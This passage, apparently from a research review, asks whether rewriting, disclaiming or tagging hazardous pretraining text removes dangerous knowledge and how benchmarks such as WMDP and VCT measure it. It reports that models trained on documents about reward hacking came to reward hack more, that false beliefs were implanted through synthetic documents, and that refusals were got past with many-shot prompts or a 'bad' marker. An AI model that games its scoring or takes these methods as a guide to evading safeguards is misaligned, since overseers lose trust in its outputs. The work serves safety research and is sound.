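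A weak model can do the rewriting. Lee and colleagues tried eleven set-ups for producing the auxiliary views, and accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases alone. The rewriting model with the least knowledge of the subjects produced the most useful text, since the task only required rearranging the text provided.

Developers building a production model found a smaller benefit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes short training runs on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a set of questions. Repeating the pages gave a score of 59.5%. Training on rewrites alone added 2.3 points, combining them with the repeated pages added 4.6, and including questions as well added 6.9. One rewrite invented a scene in which a guide on a riverboat says that Saint Petersburg was founded in 1703, keeping the date from the original page.

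Several of the team's methods stopped giving significant gains when combined or used at a larger scale. But in the team's medical experiments, models trained on rewritten articles scored substantially higher than models trained on the originals. The choice of rewriting model mattered in those experiments, contrary to what Lee and colleagues found.

### Rephrasing ordinary web text

Developers also rewrite text for a reason unrelated to safety: good web text is running short, and rewritten pages give a model more to learn from. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) was an early example. Its method, WRAP, prompts a language model to rewrite web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers.

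Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind *Kimi K2* (2025), rephrased the knowledge-rich part of its training data. A summary titled *kimi K2* reports that training repeatedly on the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while training on ten rephrasings gave 28.9%. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) reports that the final data included at most two rephrasings of each text.

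Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rephrasing can reduce the need for original text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens. Mixing in 32 rephrasings of each document lowered the loss on unseen web pages from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that a model trained without rephrasings would need 1.48 times as much original text to do as well. The first 32 rephrasings gave most of the benefit.

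Joining all the versions of a document into one "megadoc", instead of scattering them through the data, got more from the same documents and raised the figure to 1.64. Another kind of megadoc, the original with machine-written reasoning inserted between its parts, reached 1.80. All of these models still trained on the originals, so the experiment shows what rewrites add, but not what happens when they replace the source.

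*RePro* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to train a small rewriter to improve the quality of a page while keeping its meaning, structure and length. The rewrites preserved 95% of the key points in the originals, and the rewriter left out up to 92% fewer points than rewriters guided only by a prompt. Adding the rewrites to the original text raised average benchmark scores by a relative 3.7% to 14.5%, depending on the size of the model trained on the text.

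Rephrasing can also hurt performance. In the RePro experiments, adding WRAP's versions lowered a 2.8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.354 to 0.340. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) trained models on rephrased pages alone, and they scored 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points lower than models trained on the original pages. The drop was smallest for a version written as if for a toddler and largest for one in difficult language.

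In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared twelve prompts for the rewriting model. Most of their tests used training data that was half rewritten text and half ordinary web text. The best existing web dataset averaged 13.77 across their benchmarks.

| Rewritten as | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 |
| Tables | 14.83 |
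| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Encyclopedia-style prose | 13.14 |
| Extracted knowledge | 11.81 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most plain rephrasing adds little to good web text. But the score of 13.77 comes from a different dataset than the one they rewrote. Training on the source pages alone scored 11.82, and every prompt except the one for extracting knowledge clearly beat that. For tutorials, training on the rewritten text without any web text lowered the score from 14.30 to 12.32, still higher than the score for the source pages.

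Benchmarks like these are a poor guide to whether a particular fact survives. Niklaus and colleagues found that one rewriting model produced complete solutions in only 68% of its maths problems, while another did so every time. Training on the first model's output nevertheless produced the better model, apparently because that output was more varied. Scores could therefore rise even if the rewriter dropped details, or fall even if it preserved every quantity in a recipe.

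### What this suggests for hazardous text

Suppose again that bread were dangerous, and that one forum post gave the 320 ml of water. A developer asks a rewriting model for five versions of the post, such as a warning, a news report and a classroom discussion, and tells it to keep the information. A model trained on these versions sees the 320 ml in five settings instead of one. If it learns the recipe as Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned the biographies, it will answer questions about bread more reliably than if it had trained on the original post alone. R would be greater than 1, and the safety treatment would have made the hazardous fact easier to retrieve.

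Applying these results to hazardous text is an extrapolation from harmless facts. The experiments used birthdays, court opinions and encyclopedia pages, and their rewriters had no instructions to condemn or warn, so neither 96.6% nor an R of 2.8 is a forecast for a weapons protocol. The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject being harmless, though, because the training loss is computed the same way for any subject.

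Rewriting for efficiency could have the same effect unintentionally. If a polite technical article gets past a toxicity classifier, a rephrasing system may select it for several new versions because it contains a lot of knowledge. Some useful formats would make the problem worse. The tutorial prompt that Niklaus and colleagues tested is an instruction to write clear, numbered steps, even if the source only described the process in passing. Rewriting could also bring back a badly spelt post that a quality filter would otherwise have removed. Nearly two-thirds of the rewritten text that passed RePro's quality filter came from pages whose originals had failed it.

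Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training. If they rewrite the pages before this step, five copies of the same post may become five different texts that the duplicate filter misses.

The case that paraphrasing helps a model learn facts is weaker when one rewrite replaces one original. The training text then still gives the fact in only one wording, and nothing in the biography experiments suggests that a single new wording helps. Any gain would have to come from the new genre. Even several rewrites may be less varied than they look. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from one rewriting model began with the same word, "Problem:".

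Weak rewriters also lose detail. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the rephrasings averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, and they describe the rephrasings as generally less detailed. Developers who want to keep the facts are already correcting this. *AFCS* (2026) describes a system that first lists the individual facts in a page, down to table rows and numbers, and then generates text for each one, because a rewriter without such a list favours the most prominent content.

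But several versions can make up for one another's omissions, just as several source documents can. If a rewriter kept each quantity 95% of the time, roughly RePro's rate for key points, and omissions were independent, one version of the bread recipe would have about a 63% chance of containing all nine quantities. Across five versions, each quantity would almost certainly appear at least once.

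## Experiments with negation, disclaimers and warning labels

A rewriting model can keep every quantity in a recipe and still try to stop people from using it. It can deny that the recipe is right, warn readers not to follow it, or add a tag that marks the page's source or quality. Only a denial disputes the fact:

| Device | Example | Effect on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "It is false that this loaf needs 320 ml of water." | Disputes it |
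| Warning | "Nobody should bake this loaf, which needs 320 ml of water." | Concedes it |
| Tag | "[Unreliable source] This loaf needs 320 ml of water." | Leaves it open |

A warning on a hazardous procedure implies that the procedure works, since one that didn't work would have little need for a warning. So even if models always treated denied claims as false, we would learn little about how they respond to warnings.

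A denial contains the number it denies. A model that had learned the denial could still answer "How much water do people wrongly recommend?" with 320 ml, and an attacker would ignore the "wrongly". We therefore need to know both what a model asserts when asked an ordinary question and whether a determined person can extract the denied content.

Many of the experiments concern only fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset. Such a model has already learned what "false" means, so a disclaimer is more likely to work on it than on a model early in pretraining. If disclaimers fail in fine-tuning, they will probably fail in pretraining too. However, these experiments often devote thousands of documents to a single claim, and a disclaimer that would have worked on one web page might fail against that much repetition.

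### Denying a statement

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran a small test of plain negation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model on statements that an invented name is, or is not, a certain famous person. The model had absorbed the "is" statements better when asked directly who a name referred to, but not when asked about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in. Either the model partly ignored the "not", or it learned too little from both kinds of statement for a difference to appear.

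Larger experiments come from research on implanting false facts. For *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues had a language model write thousands of news reports, textbook passages and other documents that took a false claim for granted. They then fine-tuned another model on these documents as if they were extra pretraining data. They say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts.

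Their main experiments fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents at a time. The model then answered as if all but the most implausible claims were true, and results were similar for several other models. However, its answers could depend on how the question was asked. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that rule to solve physics problems. But when it was given descriptions of both the false law and the real inverse-square law and had to choose between them, it chose the real one.

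Those documents presented their claims as true. *Believe It or Not* used the same method on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and tested what happens when the documents are labeled as false. One version began each document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were false.

Both disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the one about gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model could understand the disclaimers. When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not. A more conspicuous label, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

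Even without disclaimers, the more probability the model assigned to a false claim before fine-tuning, the more strongly its answers reflected the claim afterwards. On most tests, this initial probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims. The facts in a working procedure are true and fit what a model has learned about related subjects, so they should resemble the plausible claims more than the egregious ones. If so, calling them false would do little to stop a model from asserting them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments implanted only false claims.

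### When framing did prevent belief

One kind of framing kept the model from adopting false facts. The team fine-tuned it on conversations whose prompts listed the facts, labeled them false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without the prompt, the model treated none of them as true. The conversation format alone doesn't explain this, because ordinary disclaimers in conversations again weakened only egregious claims. In documents, the instruction to pretend blocked the egregious claims but not all the others.

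The team suggests that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Another possible reason is that the prompt already contained the facts, so the model could predict the replies without storing anything. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false facts and had little effect.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a related set-up in which each fine-tuning document came with a block of text that stated the false fact, and the loss excluded that block. The resulting belief was stronger than a prompt alone could produce, but it gave way when someone argued with the model over several turns. Belief was firmer in models fine-tuned on a single fact without such a block. Those models also had 10,000 documents per fact instead of 200 to 500, so the block may not be the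 reason for the difference.

Presenting hazardous procedures as fiction in the training data would be risky, because a user can ask a model to play a role. The fine-tuning experiment measured which claims the model treated as true in its ordinary role, and a model could pass that test while still being able to recite the false facts. To check, a researcher would have to tell the model to resume the pretence without restating the facts in the prompt.

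Belief is also hard to measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts. For weapons knowledge, this uncertainty matters less than whether the content is available from the model, because an attacker can use a correct instruction even if the model regards it as false.

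### Replacing the fact

Wang and colleagues also tested whether false facts could displace dangerous true ones. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on incorrect information about four dangerous topics, then tried to get past its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance. Under this attack, the original model gave true information, while the fine-tuned one almost always gave the false version. Its general abilities were roughly unchanged.

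This is good evidence that new training text can change what an attacker gets. But the text worked by supplying different content, whereas a disclaimer only adds a comment to the original. Wang and colleagues were also trying to override facts that the model had learned in pretraining, and those facts may have survived. They note that many earlier methods for removing knowledge left it in the weights, where a little more fine-tuning could recover it, and they propose retraining as a stricter test of their own method. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related approach with corrupted biology documents.

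### Warning against a true statement

Warnings matter most for safety rewriting, but the experiments on them mainly measure behaviour. In the pretraining experiments by Maini and colleagues, the rewritten pages lowered compliance with harmful requests only modestly, to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and then adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. These figures measure compliance and can't show whether the model forgot anything.

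Sam and colleagues provide a rough measure of knowledge. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced this package of rewritten pages and refusals at different times. Until then, each model saw only pages that a classifier had scored as safe. They tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions:

| Package introduced | TriviaQA accuracy |
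|---|---|
| At the start | 12.7% |
| After 20% of pretraining | 10.0% |
| After 60% of pretraining | 5.8% |
| Never | 6.0% |

The model trained on the package throughout answered about twice as many questions as the one trained without it. We would expect this if the model learned facts from the rewritten pages despite their disclaimers. But the test can't trace an answer to a particular page, and the package changed the training data in other ways. The questions also weren't about hazardous subjects, so the result is suggestive at best.

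Other experiments show that commentary can change a model's habits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in the way a task is scored, but contained no demonstrations. The models then exploited such flaws more often or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

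In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, between pretraining and alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Anthropic now uses synthetic documents consistent with its written principles for Claude as one step in aligning the model.

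These results support using rewritten text to shape models' dispositions. They also suggest caution about what warnings describe, since Hu and colleagues' models changed their behaviour after training on documents that described a practice without demonstrating it. A warning that explains in detail how people misuse something might have a similar effect, although Hu and colleagues did not test warnings about weapons.

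### Tags for reliable sources

Some tags do change what a model learns from a text. In their main experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people invented names and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage combined definitions of the names with questions and answers about the people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for those that did not. The second stage contained new definitions with both strings but no questions.

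Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant. The team found the same effect in other models, including a tiny one trained from scratch, and it was stronger in larger models. The effect weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole dataset, although the model then did worse on every kind of question.

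The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, with essentially identical losses, but it made less use of the unreliable ones when answering questions. Someone who prompted it with the start of an unreliable definition would probably still get the rest.

The effect also depended on the rest of the training data contradicting the statements that followed the unreliable string, which meant that discounting those statements helped the model predict the answers. A working hazardous procedure agrees with other texts on its subject, so discounting it would not help prediction in the same way, however often a warning appears in front of it.

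*Believe It or Not* found that signs of authority in the documents made little difference to how well fine-tuning implanted a claim. The results were similar whether the documents named famous people and institutions, obscure invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief in the claim on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text.

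For pretraining, the best evidence that tags affect learning comes from a later experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained models on data that was seven-eighths junk and one-eighth text containing useful facts. When the junk was random facts, the models stored much less useful knowledge unless they were trained far longer. Putting a special symbol before the useful text partly reversed this effect. With the symbol, 300 exposures to each useful fact gave about the same result as 100 exposures without any junk.

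The tag did affect how much the model stored, but it marked text worth learning and made the model learn more. A hazard tag might do the reverse, as a developer could hope, or it might make the model learn more of the hazardous text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which web domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them, and a tag reserved for dangerous technical documents would identify a rich source.

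Tags can also control when knowledge appears in a model's output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the web address in front of each training page, which made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to the prompt could then reduce harmful output. The developers removed the addresses near the end of training so that the model would also work without them. In the experiments by Higuchi and colleagues, labels made knowledge hard to reach on short prompts that lacked them. If a hazard tag had the same effect, a similar final phase without tags might undo the protection.

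The fine-tuning method in *Believe It or Not* also shows that a model can believe a claim without readily volunteering it. The team began every synthetic document with a neutral tag, excluded that tag from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. These two measures made the model less inclined to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions, which it had kept doing without them, but it still believed the claim.

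### Conditional training

Conditional training uses tags to separate good text from bad. In an early experiment, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and a marker for "good" or "bad" went in front of it. If x₁ to xₙ are now the sentences of a document and c₁ to cₙ their markers, the loss is

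L = −Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁) + log p(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)]

The first term rewards the model for predicting the marker, and the second rewards it for predicting the sentence after the marker, whether that sentence is good or bad. When the model generates text, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker.

The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also roughly matched an ordinary one on tests of language ability, whereas filtering out the bad text reduced performance more on some tasks. Korbak and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model learns from all of the training data without imitating the bad part, but when that data includes hazardous text, the model learns the hazardous knowledge too.

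In a test of how well the protection held up, another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output and improved them over ten rounds. The scores for bad output rose from round to round with no clear plateau, though on toxicity the conditionally trained model remained up to ten times better than an ordinary one. Someone with access to the weights could try the simpler attack of starting the text with the "bad" marker.

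Korbak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, which is closer to weapons knowledge because the harm lies in exact details. Conditional training again produced the best, or nearly the best, combination of safety and ability. But the score measured how much personal information appeared in the model's output, not whether the model could complete a particular person's phone number when given the preceding text.

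Another method changed the loss itself, so that training lowered the probability of bad tokens. This produced the model most resistant to hostile prompts on toxicity, but on personal information it reduced the score only slightly and produced the least resistant model. Penalising bad text directly therefore does not guarantee that a model will not release exact details either.

Maini and colleagues inserted a single tag at random in about 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict the tag when the text was becoming harmful. While generating an answer, their software compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

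After fine-tuning on maths, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when the tags were in its pretraining data, and about 30% when they appeared only in fine-tuning. Early tagging made refusal more durable. Sam and colleagues found a matching change inside their models, where introducing the interventions earlier made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text, especially with tags. But the search method is part of the software that runs the model, so a user of an open-weight model can avoid it by running the model with ordinary software.

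Maini and colleagues themselves argue that "alignment is not unlearning" when they discuss safety training after pretraining. Chen and colleagues object that conditional training still teaches the harmful knowledge. Both claims are arguments rather than measurements. The training loss strongly supports the objection but doesn't show how much of the harmful knowledge survives, and Allen-Zhu and Li showed that tags can change how much knowledge a model stores.

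A researcher could find out with a test modelled on the experiment on personal information. The researcher would plant invented phone numbers in the training data, several times each, and have the classifier mark them as bad. After training, the researcher would give the model the text before each number and count how many it completes, first with the "good" marker and then with the "bad" one. The researcher would also train two comparison models, one in the ordinary way and one without the numbers, to calculate R for each marker. If R were close to 1 with the "bad" marker, Chen and colleagues would be right, even if the model never produced a phone number after the "good" marker.

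## How hazardous knowledge is measured

To calculate R, the share of knowledge that survives rewriting, researchers must measure how much a model knows about the hazardous core. A public test of dangerous facts would reveal them, and outsiders couldn't check results from a secret test. Researchers therefore often use public questions about related but less dangerous knowledge, and assume that a model with one kind of knowledge is likely to have the other.

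### How experts wrote WMDP

One of the most widely used tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the test at a cost of more than $200,000. They first set out the stages of building a weapon at which a model might help, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge someone would need at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

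The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information. Suppose the bread recipe with 320 ml of water were too dangerous to publish. A precursor question might be about how yeast makes dough rise, a neighbour question about pizza dough, and a component question about kneading on its own. The answers wouldn't add up to the recipe, but someone who knew the recipe would probably get most of them right.

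The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged each biology and chemistry question, and the team checked the set against US export controls. The original paper counts 4,157 questions, but the current version is smaller, as *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge in trained models, records:

| Subject | Original paper | Current version |
|---|---|---|
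| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The cyber set is the least suitable for measuring stored facts. In the original version, 1,090 of its questions are in categories about reviewing code or analyzing network traffic. A model can work out many of those answers from the code or data in the question, so deleting or rewriting a few documents might hardly change the model's score.

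Li and colleagues also tested whether the harmless questions are a good proxy for dangerous ones. They had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they tested two models on these before and after a procedure for removing hazardous knowledge. Each time, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, but the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, so any trick that worked on one set would probably have worked on the other.

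### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses at random gets 25% of four-option questions right, so raw accuracy overstates how much a model knows. Suppose a model trained on all available recipes scores 65% on a four-option baking test, and one trained without bread recipes scores 45%. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing would give leaves 40 and 20, so the second model has kept half of the first one's knowledge, rather than the 69% (45/65) that the raw scores suggest.

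The subtraction follows from a simple model of guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75

The two baking models would then know about 53% and 27% of the answers, which is again a ratio of two to one.

R doesn't need this correction because it uses only differences between scores, so the 25 points cancel out. The correction matters when a paper reports a single score or the percentage by which a treatment reduced it.

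### Answering without knowing

The 25% expected from random guessing is too low a baseline for WMDP's biology set. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, possibly because the question writers added qualifications to the right answers to make them strictly true. The paper's model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8%, which is 28 points above chance but only 7 points above the longest-answer rule, which requires no knowledge of biology.

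The team then gave three other models the four options without the question. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions. Three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20. The team removed those 405 questions and calls the remaining 868 the robust subset.

The subset is an improvement, but the division is rough. A baker given four statements about yeast, only one of them true, could pick the true one without seeing the question, so some of the 405 excluded questions may test real knowledge. The remaining 868 also include questions that one or two of the models answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

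A second version removes the comparison between options altogether. In this cloze version, the model sees only the question, and the tester calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation. For an answer of m tokens, a₁ to aₘ, the score is the average log probability:

S = (1/m) × [log p(a₁ | question) + … + log p(aₘ | question, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)]

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens prevents a bias toward short answers. If a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.3 and each token of a six-token answer a probability of 0.6, the log-probabilities add up to −2.4 and −3.1, so the short answer would score higher. Their averages are −1.2 and −0.5, so the long answer scores higher instead. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those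 with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

Scores fall sharply on both versions:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

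Gemma beats the *Deep Ignorance* model by 8 points on the full set and by 9 on the robust subset, but the two are level on the cloze version. Gemma's lead may therefore come from comparing the answer options better, not from more knowledge of biology. But the cloze version can understate a model's knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact can still give a low probability to the test's wording of it.

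A model might also score badly because it has seen few multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

Shortcuts would cancel out of R if all three models used them equally well, though they would still narrow the gap between the models and make R less precise. If one model used them better than the others, R would be wrong.

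### Ordinary models now score highly

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP scores for an open-weight model built for programming, Code World Model, and for three other open models:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% |

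Two of the four are specialised coding models, and they still answered about four in five biology questions correctly. Meta nevertheless concluded that releasing Code World Model would add no serious risk beyond models already available. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that a smaller commercial model scored about 82% in biology and 71% in chemistry, and describes such scores as typical of frontier models. In the newer *Beam Model Technical Report*, the chemistry scores of recent open models range from 58.6% to 78.2%.

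These figures are not strictly comparable, because the testers scored answers differently. Meta had the models write out their answers, and gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones. The Beam team counted whichever letter from A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model couldn't refuse, but it also couldn't reason before choosing.

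The Beam team's method is safer for an experiment on rewriting, because a model pretrained on warnings may refuse far more often than gpt-oss-120b did.

### What the questions leave out

Li and colleagues warn that a high score on WMDP does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) compare WMDP to a science quiz. They consider a low score on such tests good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score highly ambiguous.

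Meta's other tests show how much WMDP can miss. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were level on WMDP's biology questions, but on BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, Llama scored 15.9% and gpt-oss-120b 25.0%. On WMDP's cyber questions, Llama scored highest of the four models and gpt-oss-120b lowest, yet gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 40 practical hacking challenges and Llama solved 7. Most of these models date from 2025, so their low hacking scores don't show what newer models can do.

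To test knowledge of whole procedures, Meta had experts write 60 full protocols for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, then turned the protocols into 400 questions about which step comes next, which is out of order and which is missing. The four models scored between 43.6% and 51.0%. This private test comes closer than WMDP to measuring the most hazardous knowledge, because someone following a procedure needs to know the order of the steps as well as the individual facts.

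Planning is harder to test in this way, and a written test can't measure manual skill. Ho and Berg discuss tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing or watching. They also point out that existing tests hardly cover access to a well-equipped laboratory. These gaps matter a great deal for estimating uplift but less for R, since rewriting a document doesn't change anyone's manual skill or access to a laboratory. But a test of isolated facts could give a misleading R if a rewrite kept the facts but lost their order or the troubleshooting advice.

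### A harder test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) focuses on that kind of advice. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that developed it with the Center for AI Safety, the test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment failed. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg report that the question writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet, and that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

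The Beam team used questions with four to ten statements each, and the model must select every correct statement and no others. There is no partial credit. Guessing at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024, so guessing helps much less than on WMDP.

Models now outscore the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, better than 94% of the virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Open-weight models perform at a similar level. On the 107 text-only questions in a newer version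 of the test, where experts averaged 21.1%, the Beam team measured 56.4% for GLM-5.2 and 52% for Beam.

VCT is better evidence than WMDP of whether a model could help in a laboratory, but it would be a poor way to calculate R. If the answers aren't online, a tester can't trace them to a document that a developer deleted or rewrote. The small models in most pretraining experiments might also score so low that the three versions look alike.

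All-or-nothing marking also distorts R. Suppose every question has six statements and a model judges each one independently. The model trained on the original documents judges 90% of statements correctly, the one trained on rewrites 85%, and the one trained without the documents 60%. Counted by statement, R is 25/30, or 0.83. If a question counts only when all six judgments are correct, the scores are 0.9⁶, 0.85⁶ and 0.6⁶, or 53%, 38% and 5%, and R falls to 0.68. The model trained on rewrites then appears to have lost almost a third of the knowledge, although it lost only a sixth.

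### Testing what survives a rewrite

WMDP and VCT were not designed to show what happened to particular documents. An experiment on rewriting needs questions about the content of the documents that the developer treated, and the experimenter should write them before the rewriting begins. For the bread post, they might look like this:

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
| A quantity | How probable does the model find 280, 320, 360 and 400 ml of water for 500 g of flour? |
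| The order of steps | Does the baker shape the dough before or after it has doubled in size? |
| Troubleshooting | What should the baker do if the loaf sounds dull? |
| The whole procedure | Write out the recipe. How many of the nine quantities and six steps are right? |

*Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers, both with and without the abstract in the prompt. A rewriting experiment could adapt this method by testing a model with the original document in the prompt and then with the rewritten one. If the model can answer from the original but not from the rewrite, the rewriter probably lost the fact. If it can answer from the rewrite but a model pretrained on that rewrite can't answer without it in the prompt, the fact was in the training data and the pretrained model either didn't learn it or couldn't retrieve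 it.

The questions should also be framed differently from the rewritten text. If the developer turned forum posts into lessons and the test resembles a lesson, the model trained on rewrites may score higher because the style is familiar. If the developer added a refusal to every document, a test in the same style may make the model refuse and appear ignorant. A shopping list or a half-finished recipe card would avoid both problems, as long as neither version of the documents used that format. Wording can also bias the result, particularly in a cloze test, where an answer copied from the rewritten text would favour the model trained on it.

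Familiarity with the subject can raise scores even when the training text contains no correct answers. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores on the biology tests, and suggests that the models may have become better at exploiting shortcuts. A tester could check for this by adding questions on the same subject whose answers appear in none of the treated documents. If the model trained on rewrites also scored higher on those questions than the model trained without the documents, some of its advantage on the original questions would not come from the hazardous core.

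The test also needs enough questions to measure R precisely. If a model trained with the original documents scored 60% and one trained without them scored 50%, an R of 1 and an R of 0.5 would differ by only 5 points of accuracy. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could easily hide that difference. Giving every model the same questions reduces this error, and training several models on each version of the data would show how much scores vary between training runs.

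## Pretraining experiments that delete hazardous text

Several teams have trained two of the three models needed to calculate R, one on the original documents and one without them. The models trained without the documents scored lower on knowledge tests, but the size of the drop depended on the test and on how well the team had identified the text to delete.

### How much a filtered model still knows

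The most detailed results come from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and more questions and answers.

The team's filter had two stages. The first was a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on dual-use biology. Any document with at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier that judged the whole text. The first stage takes little compute because it only looks up words, and more than 90% of documents passed it without further checks. In tests it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless, and the classifier was there to keep those from being removed.

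The team filtered mostly without the classifier. Its "strong" filter deleted everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. Its "weak" filter also deleted every flagged web document, but used the classifier on the final mixture and deleted 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so less training does not explain why they knew less.

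The table gives accuracy on the robust subset of WMDP's biology questions and on the cloze version. "Knowledge kept" is the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that remained after filtering.

| Model | Robust subset | Knowledge kept | Cloze version | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.20% | 100% | 36.34% | 100% |
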